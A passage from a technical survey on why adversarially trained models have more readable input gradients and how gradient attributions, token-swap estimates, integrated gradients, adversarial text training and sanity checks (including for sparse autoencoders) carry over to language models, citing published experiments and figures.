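where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the radius grows. Take $\mu=(1,\,0.2)$ and variances of 1 and 0.01. The standard gradient is then $(1,\,20)$, about 76 degrees away from the line between the two centres. With $\lambda=4$ the angle is about 32 degrees, and with $\lambda=1$ about 14. Following the robust gradient therefore takes a point of one class more directly towards the other class. The theorem guarantees an improvement only for the worst possible $\mu$, not for every one.

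The best-known objections concern a different part of the argument, in which Tsipras and colleagues used their example to show that robustness can reduce accuracy. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the perturbed inputs in a version of that example are not adversarial examples, because the shift is so large that the altered input really is more likely to belong to the other class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes from measurements on image test sets that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because images from different classes are rarely close together. Both objections could be right without affecting the account of gradients, which requires only that standard networks use non-robust features, not that they have to.

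A bigger gap is that the mathematics doesn't imply that $x_1$ is readable. With images, readability comes from training against changes that people also ignore. For a language model, the training radius would have to cover the differences between embeddings that don't matter to readers and exclude the differences that do. Otherwise the remaining features could be just as obscure as those training removed.

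The penalty $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ also tends to push many weights to exactly zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer, using a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks, training converges to a classifier that, among the most accurate ones, minimises a mixture of complexity and the average $\ell_1$ size of the gradient. The $\ell_1$ term favours gradients that are zero for most pixels.

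In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ training made gradients sparser, even at small radii that barely affected accuracy, but training against $\ell_2$ attacks did not. Since $\ell_2$-trained networks also have recognisable gradients, sparsity can't be the main reason robust models' gradients are readable. Sparsity would probably help even less with text, because a pixel is a place in a picture, while one of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 Small embedding generally has no meaning of its own. The proof also assumes that data can occur anywhere in the input space, whereas token embeddings are isolated points.

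### Distance from the decision boundary

A gradient might look like the object simply because it resembles the input image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues showed in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) that, for a linear classifier, this resemblance is the same quantity as robustness.

Suppose the classifier follows the sign of $\langle x,z\rangle$, the sum of the products of pixels and weights. To change the sign, a perturbation must cancel the whole of $\langle x,z\rangle$. A perturbation of length $r$ changes the score most when it points along $z$, where it changes it by $r\|z\|$. The distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the label changes, is therefore

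$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $z$. For an "image" of two pixels, $(3, 4)$, a gradient of $(1, 0)$ puts the boundary at a distance of 3. A gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points the same way as the image, puts it at 5, the furthest possible.

For other classifiers, Etmann and colleagues define the alignment of the gradient with the image by the same formula, using the score $\Psi$ of the predicted class:

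$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}$$

The numerator of alignment is the absolute value of the sum of the gradient-times-input attributions. Alignment no longer matches the distance to the decision boundary if the classifier adds a constant to its score. For example, with a gradient of $(4, -3)$ and a constant of 10, the image $(3, 4)$ has an alignment of zero but is at a distance of 2 from the boundary.

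Without such constants, many image networks would be close to the simple case. Doubling the input would double every score, so $\Psi(x)=\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle$ would hold. Alignment, if computed from the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its nearest rival, would then equal the distance estimated from the gradients at $x$. Real networks do have constants, and their gradients also change between $x$ and the decision boundary.

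Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship on networks trained with a penalty on large gradients. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several strengths of the penalty. On both datasets, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary had a larger median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment eventually levelled off.

The results for individual images were much weaker. Images further from the boundary had better-aligned gradients within one MNIST network, but distance and alignment had no visible correlation within one ImageNet network. If distance from the boundary made a gradient resemble its image, the relationship should have held image by image there too. Etmann and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to how non-linear ImageNet networks are, and conjecture that the penalty made them more linear. If so, the link between robustness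 and alignment is partly a side effect of the training method.

The explanation also assumes that a gradient is readable if it resembles the input. This is plausible for photographs but has problems even on MNIST, where black pixels have the value zero and so add nothing to the numerator, even when the absence of a stroke matters. In a language model, a gradient that resembled a token's embedding would only identify the token already in the text, without showing which tokens mattered.

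The relationship does not hold in some text models. BERT adds each token's embedding to a vector for its position, then rescales the sum to a standard size. Doubling the sum before this step therefore has essentially no effect on the output. This means the gradient with respect to the sum must be at right angles to the sum itself, so their alignment is zero however robust the model is.

### Robustness off the data manifold

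Nearly every possible grid of pixels looks like static. Researchers often picture natural images as a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, inside the space of all grids. A small step along the surface might turn a dog's head slightly, while a step off it adds something that no photograph contains.

Kim and colleagues used this idea to explain readable gradients. They trained an image generator to project images onto an approximate manifold, then measured how far each adversarial example was from its projection. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, adversarial examples for robust networks were closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and stronger adversarial training brought them closer still. They conjectured that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes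 the tilt.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the idea exact for small perturbations. They split the gradient into a part along the manifold, $\nabla^{\text{on}}f$, and a part at right angles to it, $\nabla^{\text{off}}f$. Very small random noise $u$ changes the output by about $\nabla f(x)^\top u$. Averaging the square of this change gives

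$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\;\approx\;\frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

If the parts of the gradient along the data manifold and perpendicular to it have lengths of 3 and 1, off-manifold noise accounts for a tenth of the squared change in the model's output. A model is therefore insensitive to off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient lies nearly along the manifold.

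Lying on the manifold isn't enough to make a gradient readable, because the gradient could still highlight the sofa behind a dog. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that a Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives the true probability of every class, has gradients only on the signal. They hypothesise that people can read a gradient exactly when it lies on the signal.

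Ordinary robust training treats every direction alike, so it isn't obvious why it should favour off-manifold robustness. Srinivas and colleagues argue that only sensitivity along the manifold helps a network classify the training images. When training penalises sensitivity in all directions, the network can therefore become less sensitive off the manifold without losing accuracy. They present this as an informal argument.

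In their experiments, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, provided an estimate of the manifold. To measure readability, they compared each gradient with the direction that a diffusion model gives for making the image more probable, and scored the resemblance with LPIPS, an automatic measure of how similar two pictures look to people. They found three regimes:

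| Regime | Sensitivity to noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High off the manifold | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low off the manifold, little changed along it | High | Closest to the diffusion model's |
| Excessive robustness | Low in both | Falls steeply | Resemblance declines |

In networks trained on small ImageNet pictures, resemblance also peaked and then declined. To test the claim about signal, Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. A standard network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

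This is good evidence that readability depends on which perturbations a model ignores, not only how many. But the CIFAR-10 measure doesn't fully test the hypothesis. A diffusion model's direction covers the whole picture, including any distractor, so a gradient can resemble it without being confined to the signal. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this direction is only a stand-in for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier.

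*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) applies the manifold account to attacks that reconstruct people's faces from face-recognition models. More robust models generally had gradients with more recognisable structure, and those of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose and mouth.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a limit to the effect far from any photograph. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was at least 90% confident of a chosen class. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled, as

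$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images in direction $j$. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class fill about 10 dimensions by this measure. The images from a standard network filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available and looked like static.

Across 18 networks, more robust ones had lower dimensions, but even the most robust averaged about 250. A network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images still produced only static. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable animals, and only for their lowest-dimensional classes, such as deer, which had a dimension of 80.

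These results also show that off-manifold robustness is local. If a network were insensitive to off-manifold directions everywhere, following its gradient would leave the initial static in place. In the best cases, following the gradient removed much of the static, so those networks must be sensitive to strong static.

For the manifold account to apply to language models, their inputs would need to lie on something like a smooth surface, with nearby points off the surface that training could cover. The task would also need distractors, meaning parts of the input that carry no information about the label. Srinivas and colleagues point out that without distractors, even an ideal gradient will not highlight particular parts of the input. A film review classifier can ignore the name of the cinema, but in next-word prediction, almost any earlier word can carry some information.

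### Gradients as boundary normals

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) starts from the idea that an explanation should describe the nearby decision boundary. "Normal" here means at right angles to the boundary. A linear classifier has only one boundary, and the gradient is normal to it. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is linear only in small regions. If the nearest boundary lies in another region, the gradient may be normal to the extension of a surface that doesn't separate two classes near the image.

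Suppose that near image $x$, moving a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $\lambda r$. If $x'$ is the nearest boundary point and $n$ is the gradient there, then

$$\|n-\nabla f(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|$$

Robust networks tend to have slowly changing gradients and therefore a small $\lambda$, which tightens the bound. But their boundaries are also further away, which loosens it, so only measurements can show which effect is larger.

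Wang and colleagues used several attacks to search for the nearest boundary point to each image, then compared the gradient there with the gradient at the image. In a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average distance between the two gradients was 8.48. In robust versions it was 0.41 after $\ell_2$ training, and 2.25 and 1.61 after $\ell_\infty$ training at radii of 4/255 and 8/255. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.9 to 1.23. Some of this drop may come from the gradients' length rather than their direction, because robust networks usually have shorter gradients. The gradients had not all been scaled to length 1, since two vectors of that length cannot be 59.9 apart.

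Wang and colleagues also tested whether boundary gradients make better explanations. They used 1,500 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the object, and measured the share of each attribution that fell inside the box. They also tried integrated gradients with the nearest boundary point as the baseline instead of a black image.

| Attribution | Standard network | Robust network, $\ell_2$ radius 3 |
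|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary point | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients from the boundary point | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The first two rows are evidence against the simplest version of the theory. If a standard network's gradient were hard to read because it didn't point along the boundary's normal, using the gradient at the boundary should have helped, but it made no difference. Robust training raised the share from 0.47 to 0.60 with either gradient, which suggests that it changes the boundary itself, as we would expect from the accounts based on features and the manifold.

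Wang and colleagues conclude instead that one piece of the boundary gives too little information, and that integrated gradients from the boundary point do better because they combine several pieces. The improvement in the last row supports this explanation, but they note that a boundary point may simply be a better baseline than a black image.

In a language model, the gradient would have to change slowly all the way from a token's embedding to the nearest boundary, which will usually lie at a point that matches no token. That boundary would also have to be an interesting one, but after "The film was very", it might separate "good" from "great". Describing it accurately would explain the choice between two near-synonyms, but not why the model predicted praise. A classifier with only two labels would avoid this problem.

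### Where the explanations disagree

The theories differ on how very strong adversarial training affects readability. The alignment and boundary-normal accounts give no reason for readability to decline as a network becomes more robust. The manifold account predicts a decline, and the experiments on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet images found one. The robust-features account also allows for a decline, because in the linear example, once the attacker can shift features by more than 1, even the strong feature can change sign and nothing useful is left to learn.

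A disagreement that nobody has settled concerns the best possible classifier. In the linear example, it scores each input by

$$2.94\,x_1+0.6\sum_{i\ge 2}x_i$$

About 95% of the weight is on the 100 weak features. All of them carry information about the label, so none is a distractor, and the gradient lies entirely on the signal. Srinivas and colleagues' hypothesis therefore implies that the gradient is readable. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it consists mostly of patterns that people can't see, so it would be unreadable even though it faithfully describes the classifier. Comparing gradients with those of a Bayes-optimal image classifier would help decide between the two hypotheses, but nobody has such a classifier.

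## How text inputs differ from images

Anyone can display an image classifier's input gradient as a picture and see whether it resembles a dog. The gradient for a token in GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers that have no names and no positions in a picture. To interpret them, researchers must choose how to turn them into words or scores, and different choices can give different explanations of the same model.

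### Reading an embedding gradient

Suppose a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings scores how positive a review is, and the review reads "not good film".

| Token | Embedding | Gradient of the score | Length (norm) of the gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| good | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| film | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.58 | −0.05 |

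Ranking by norm gives "not", "film", "good", while ranking by the product gives "good", "not", "film". Someone who saw the first ranking would probably conclude that the model had responded to the negation, and someone who saw the second would probably conclude that it had mostly relied on "good".

Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the norm measures the largest effect a tiny change to the embedding could have on the output, relative to the size of the change. Moving "not" by 0.1 could change the score by about 0.095, compared with about 0.045 for "good". But the direction that changes the score most may not lead towards any word. The product instead estimates how much the score would change if the embedding shrank to zero. The embedding of "not" has a length of only 0.22, compared with 1.12 for "good",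 so its product is small even though its gradient is the largest.

Another approach is to look for the token that the gradient points towards. The step from "not" to "good" is (0.9, 0.3), which is exactly the gradient at "not", so the fastest way to make this review more positive is to move "not" towards "good". This explanation is sensible because the numbers were chosen to make it work. With hundreds of dimensions, even the best-matching word can be a poor match, in which case it describes little of the gradient.

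### Estimating the effect of a token swap

If someone replaces a token that has embedding $e$ with one that has embedding $e'$, the output $F$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta F\approx\nabla_e F^\top(e'-e)$$

This is the first-order estimate of a token swap. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack text classifiers, with the loss in place of $F$. Trying all 50,000 tokens at each of 20 positions would take a million forward passes, but one forward and one backward pass give the gradients needed to estimate every swap.

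In the example, the estimate is +0.90 for replacing "not" with "good" and +0.60 for replacing it with "film". Either swap would make the review more positive, so "not" seems to lower the score. But gradient times input gave "not" a score of +0.15, which suggests that it raises the score. The two disagree because gradient times input compares "not" with the zero vector, while the swap compares it with another word, so even the sign of an attribution can depend on the baseline. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same formula with a baseline embedding to score each token's contribution to the output of a reward model, which grades text.

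The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from one token to the other. If the output is flat near the first token and changes only further along, the estimate misses the change, as gradient times input did for $1-\max(0,1-x)$.

*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) compares estimated and actual changes in loss for small recurrent text classifiers. The estimates generally had the right sign but the wrong size. For an untrained network, the loss fell by 0.0098 and the estimate was 0.0004. For a trained one, it fell by 0.3675 and the estimate was 0.0012, about 300 times too small. The trained network was an extreme case because it had learned to predict the label from a symbol planted in the text.

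The estimate works better for making a shortlist. In an attack on translation systems, *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) uses it to pick 50 candidate tokens for each position, then runs the model on each candidate to find the true loss. Keeping at least 10 candidates was critical to getting strong results. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses no gradients. It replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours to see how the model's sampled answers change.

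Adversarial training could make the estimate more accurate. In images, Wang and colleagues found that robust models' gradients changed much less between an image and the decision boundary. A similar effect in a language model would improve the estimate for token swaps only if it extended from one token's embedding to another's.

### Paths through points that are no token

Integrated gradients is meant to handle long jumps by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. When the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, every point on that line is the same photograph at a lower brightness, but the points between a text embedding and its baseline generally don't match any token.

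In the example, the point halfway between "good" and the zero vector is (0.5, 0.25), which is closer to "not" (distance 0.40) than to "good" (0.56). The method also moves all the tokens at once, so halfway along the path the model receives three vectors that do not correspond to words. The model was never trained on such inputs, and its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes real sentences.

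Liu and colleagues examined this in LLaMA-3.2, an open model from Meta. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first few tokens regardless of content. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. When the model had to predict someone's politics from a sentence, the plain gradient's norm was largest for "Columbia", which Liu and colleagues considered the decisive clue for "liberal". Integrated gradients obscured this clue by giving too much weight to early tokens.

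Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. From the current word, their algorithm picks a nearby word as an anchor, adjusts the anchor's coordinates so that each lies between the input and the baseline, and repeats from the anchor. The adjustment lets the method approximate the integral by a sum, but it also moves the points off real words. In tests of DistilBERT, a small language model, on short film reviews, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and searches for real words near each one.

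Sanyal and Ren's discretised version beat the original straight-line method in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, mostly on tests that delete words. Their baseline was the padding token, which fills empty space. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) repeated the comparison using the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a hidden word. The original method then beat the discretised one in all nine combinations, measured by how far the prediction fell after the top-ranked words were removed.

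This suggests that a familiar baseline matters more than staying close to real words. Enguehard's own method, which moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, did even better in most cases.

Most chatbots are built on models that predict the next token and have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models never learn to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. The paper uses a diffusion language model, which has a suitable baseline because it learns to fill in masked tokens at every position.

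The path seems to do more harm in some models than in others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients did far worse than gradient times input on Google's Gemma-3 1B, but was the best method on Gemma-3 4B for translation. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared on large language models.

### Noise, word swaps and character edits

Adversarial training needs a set of input changes that should not affect the model's output, such as small changes to the pixels of a photograph. For text, researchers have mainly used noise added to the embeddings, word swaps, and character edits.

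Adding noise to embeddings fits the min-max formula without changes, but the altered input does not correspond to any text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, presented their version only as a regulariser, a way to make a classifier generalise better. They did not call it a defence, because an attacker who can only type words could not produce the altered vectors.

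Character edits produce real text, and people can usually still understand it. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news into four topics. When they changed "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the anniversary of the South African township Soweto, the classifier switched its label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence in the new label. They also asked people to classify 600 stories, half of which contained edits that fooled the classifier. The participants' median accuracy was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones.

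An edit that looks small to a reader can still change the model's internal representation a lot. After "local" became "loral", the words closest to "loral" in the classifier's internal representation included "moral" and "coral", but "local" wasn't among the closest few.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared ways of training against such edits:

| Training | Errors on unaltered text | Attacks that succeeded |
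|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Noise on character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Character swaps chosen with the gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Adding noise to embeddings gave some protection against real edits, but much less than training on edits chosen with the gradient. Training on gradient-chosen edits had an advantage, because the model was trained on the same kind of change it was tested on.

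Swapping words in a sentence produces real text, but it can easily change the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" takes only one swap, and a sentiment classifier should change its answer. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that attacks on word-level models therefore have to limit the swaps so that the new sentence is a paraphrase of the original.

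Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one word to be swapped for another only if the cosine of the angle between their embeddings was at least 0.8 and they were the same part of speech. They also excluded very common words, such as "the", and swaps between different forms of the same word. With one or two swaps under these rules, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Some of those swaps still changed the emphasis, such as "nice" to "wonderful" in a very negative review.

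The figure of 41 shows that swaps that both fool the classifier and pass strict rules are rare. It doesn't measure how often an unrestricted swap changes the meaning, because Ebrahimi and colleagues did not ask people to judge the word swaps. Loosening the rules can change the meaning, though. In *Make Text Unlearnable*, a similarity threshold of 0.5 allowed "award-winning" to replace "charming", while a threshold of 0.9 led to "lovely".

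### What embedding noise does to the embeddings

Miyato and colleagues trained a recurrent network to classify film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. They put the embeddings of all the words in a review into one long vector, computed the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to it, and added the perturbation

$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Training could have made the classifier resist this attack just by lengthening its embeddings until a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ no longer mattered. To prevent that, the researchers rescaled the embeddings to a standard size. They also tried virtual adversarial training, which looks for the perturbation that changes the model's output most. This method doesn't need correct labels, so it can also use unlabelled reviews.

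Afterwards they looked at which words had the most similar embeddings:

| | Standard | Random noise | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of "bad" among the neighbours of "good" | 3rd | 6th | 19th | 21st |
| Position of "good" among the neighbours of "bad" | 4th | 4th | 36th | 36th |
| Cosine distance between them | 0.361 | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.464 |
| Errors on test reviews | 7.39% | 7.20% | 6.21% | 5.91% |

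The network began as a language model, which gives "good" and "bad" similar embeddings because they appear in the same places in sentences. This similarity is a risk in a sentiment classifier, since a small step from one word towards the other could reverse the label. Adversarial training moved the two words apart and brought the closest neighbours of "great" nearer to it. After virtual adversarial training, the weaker word "good" fell from 3rd to 15th among the neighbours of "great".

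This change inside the model makes sense to people, and random noise had little such effect. But the evidence comes from a few words that the researchers picked. The change also might not occur in a model trained to predict the next token. After "The film was", such a model should often assign high probability to both "good" and "bad", so separating them would help it less than it helps a sentiment classifier.

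### Steering perturbations towards real words

Noise added to embeddings doesn't correspond to words in any obvious way. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) tried matching each perturbation to the word closest to its direction. In a grammatical error detection task, this method matched the perturbation of the misused word "practise" to "UNFORTUNETELY".

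They then restricted the perturbation to combinations of directions that lead to real words:

$$r=\sum_k\alpha_k d_k,\qquad d_k=\frac{e_k-e}{\|e_k-e\|_2}$$

$e$ is the embedding of the current word, $e_k$ is the embedding of a nearby word, and $\alpha_k$ is how far $e$ moves towards $e_k$. To save computation, they used only about ten nearby words. If all the $\alpha_k$ start at zero, the initial derivative of the loss with respect to $\alpha_k$ is $g^\top d_k$, where $g$ is the gradient for the current word. This derivative equals the token-swap estimate divided by the distance between the two words' embeddings.

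The restricted perturbations were much easier to read. In a positive review, the strongest one moved "better" towards "worse". In the grammar task, it moved "practise" towards "play", the right correction. Sato and colleagues also turned the largest perturbations into word swaps, and found that changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" made a classifier label a negative review as positive.

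The perturbations are readable partly because they are restricted to directions towards words, so they can be described with words even if the model is no easier to understand than before. The word "worse" is more informative, because the method could have picked an irrelevant neighbour, but it is one of only a few examples that the researchers showed. They did not ask anyone else to rate the perturbations.

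Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, found two remaining problems with Sato and colleagues' method. It could move a word towards or away from several others at once, and it altered nearly every word in a review. Barham and Feizi instead moved each word towards only one neighbour and removed the smallest 75% of the perturbations.

They measured how natural the altered reviews were by their perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text more surprising.

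| Training | Perplexity of the altered reviews | Accuracy on unaltered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 117.93 | 92.69% |
| Unrestricted noise | 122.53 | 93.58% |
| Sato and colleagues' method | 123.86 | 93.58% |
| Barham and Feizi's method | 119.02 | 93.54% |

The lower perplexity is unsurprising because three quarters of the words stay unchanged. Barham and Feizi note that, with the best settings for each of the three methods, the altered vectors usually remained closer to the original word than to any other. A label such as "better → worse" therefore describes only the direction of a small change to the vector. The model trained on a vector still close to "better", not on the sentence with "worse" in it.

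Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, applied both unrestricted and steered perturbations to a network's attention scores instead of its embeddings.

### Why embedding noise can raise accuracy

Robust image models are often less accurate on unaltered images, as Aggarwal and colleagues found at their larger training radii. On text, adversarial noise has often had the opposite effect. Sato and colleagues reported these percentages of errors:

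| Dataset | Standard | Unrestricted noise | Steered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A likely reason is that the noise is too small to turn one word into another. Miyato and colleagues scaled their word embeddings to have a variance of 1 in each of the 256 dimensions, so a typical embedding is about 16 units long. A perturbation radius of 5 worked well on IMDB, where the average review has 239 words. Spread evenly across a review, a perturbation of that size moves each word's embedding by only $5/\sqrt{239}\approx 0.32$, or 2% of the embedding's length.

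Even if the whole perturbation went into one word, it probably couldn't turn "good" into "bad". The cosine distance between their embeddings is 0.361. If both embeddings have length 16, they are about 13.6 apart, so a vector would have to move at least 6.8 from "good" before it was closer to "bad".

The training therefore doesn't force the classifier to discard any information about which words are in the review. Ilyas and colleagues argue that image models lose accuracy because a small perturbation can reverse faint patterns that help with classification. Word embeddings are too far apart for noise of this size to have the same effect. The model only has to stop reacting strongly to tiny movements around each embedding, which never occur in real text, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

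Overfitting probably also matters. These classifiers had large vocabularies and often only tens of thousands of labelled texts, so they could easily memorise chance patterns in the training set. Miyato and colleagues found that virtual adversarial training kept the test loss low after the other methods had begun to overfit. Ebrahimi and colleagues' character swaps also reduced errors, from 8.27% to 7.65%. The swaps altered a fifth of the characters in each training text, so small perturbations can't explain the improvement.

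Virtual adversarial training doesn't always improve accuracy. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments on Rotten Tomatoes, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. They suspected that the millions of unlabelled reviews had overwhelmed the few labelled ones.

If embedding noise leaves every difference between words intact, a text model trained with it is also less likely to drop the obscure patterns that make gradients hard to read. For instance, a classifier can keep relying on the name of a website, because the noise never turns that name into another word. However, higher accuracy doesn't prove that the gradients are unreadable, since Aggarwal and colleagues' image model trained at the smallest radius also kept its accuracy and had readable gradients.

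## Tests of whether attributions on language models can be trusted

An attribution method produces scores for any model, even one that has learned nothing. To show that adversarial training improves attributions on language models, researchers therefore need tests that a misleading attribution would fail.

### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the attributions of a trained network with those of a network that cannot have learned the task. They made the second network either by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, or by training a new network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. If the attributions hardly change, they can't be explaining what the original network learned.

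On image classifiers, the plain input gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues note that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces similar pictures.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers randomised many layers, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The outline remains because both methods multiply gradients by the input. In an image of a digit, for example, the black background always scores zero, so the digit stands out. Many of the gradient pictures from robust image models avoid this problem because they show the gradient alone.

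The tests gave different results on text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated them on BERT, which they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews. The integrated-gradients scores changed as soon as they randomised the top layer, and the median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero. A token's score is a sum of many products of input and gradient values. If the gradients are random, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the score retains little of the input's own pattern. This is encouraging for text attributions, but the experiment covered only about ten sentences.

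*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing these tests necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the weights only to generate random noise would pass both. Failures can also be hard to interpret, because the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one popular similarity measure because it can stay misleadingly high when some of the input's structure survives the randomisation.

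### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The most thorough recent tests of this kind on language models concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), not input attributions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of normal Pythia models and of copies with random weights. Pythia is a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

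To score a feature, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of it based on examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. Both scored much higher than a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. The gap between the trained and random versions was larger in the smallest models.

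A random network can score well because it responds consistently to its input. For example, a feature that activates only on the word "the" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about that word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The trained models had more abstract features, but the usual score did not reflect this difference.

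Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed parts of each SAE at or near random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. These restricted SAEs did almost as well as normal ones:

| Measure (higher is better) | Normal SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
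| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of the restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal. One version let each feature's direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which allows a lot of change in a space with thousands of dimensions.

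Korznikov and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using artificial data. They made activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

Given these results, if an SAE on a robust language model had slightly lower reconstruction error or features that were easier to describe than an SAE on a standard model, that alone wouldn't show that the robust model had simpler features. Researchers would also need to know how SAEs perform on random versions of both models.

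### Changing gradients without changing predictions

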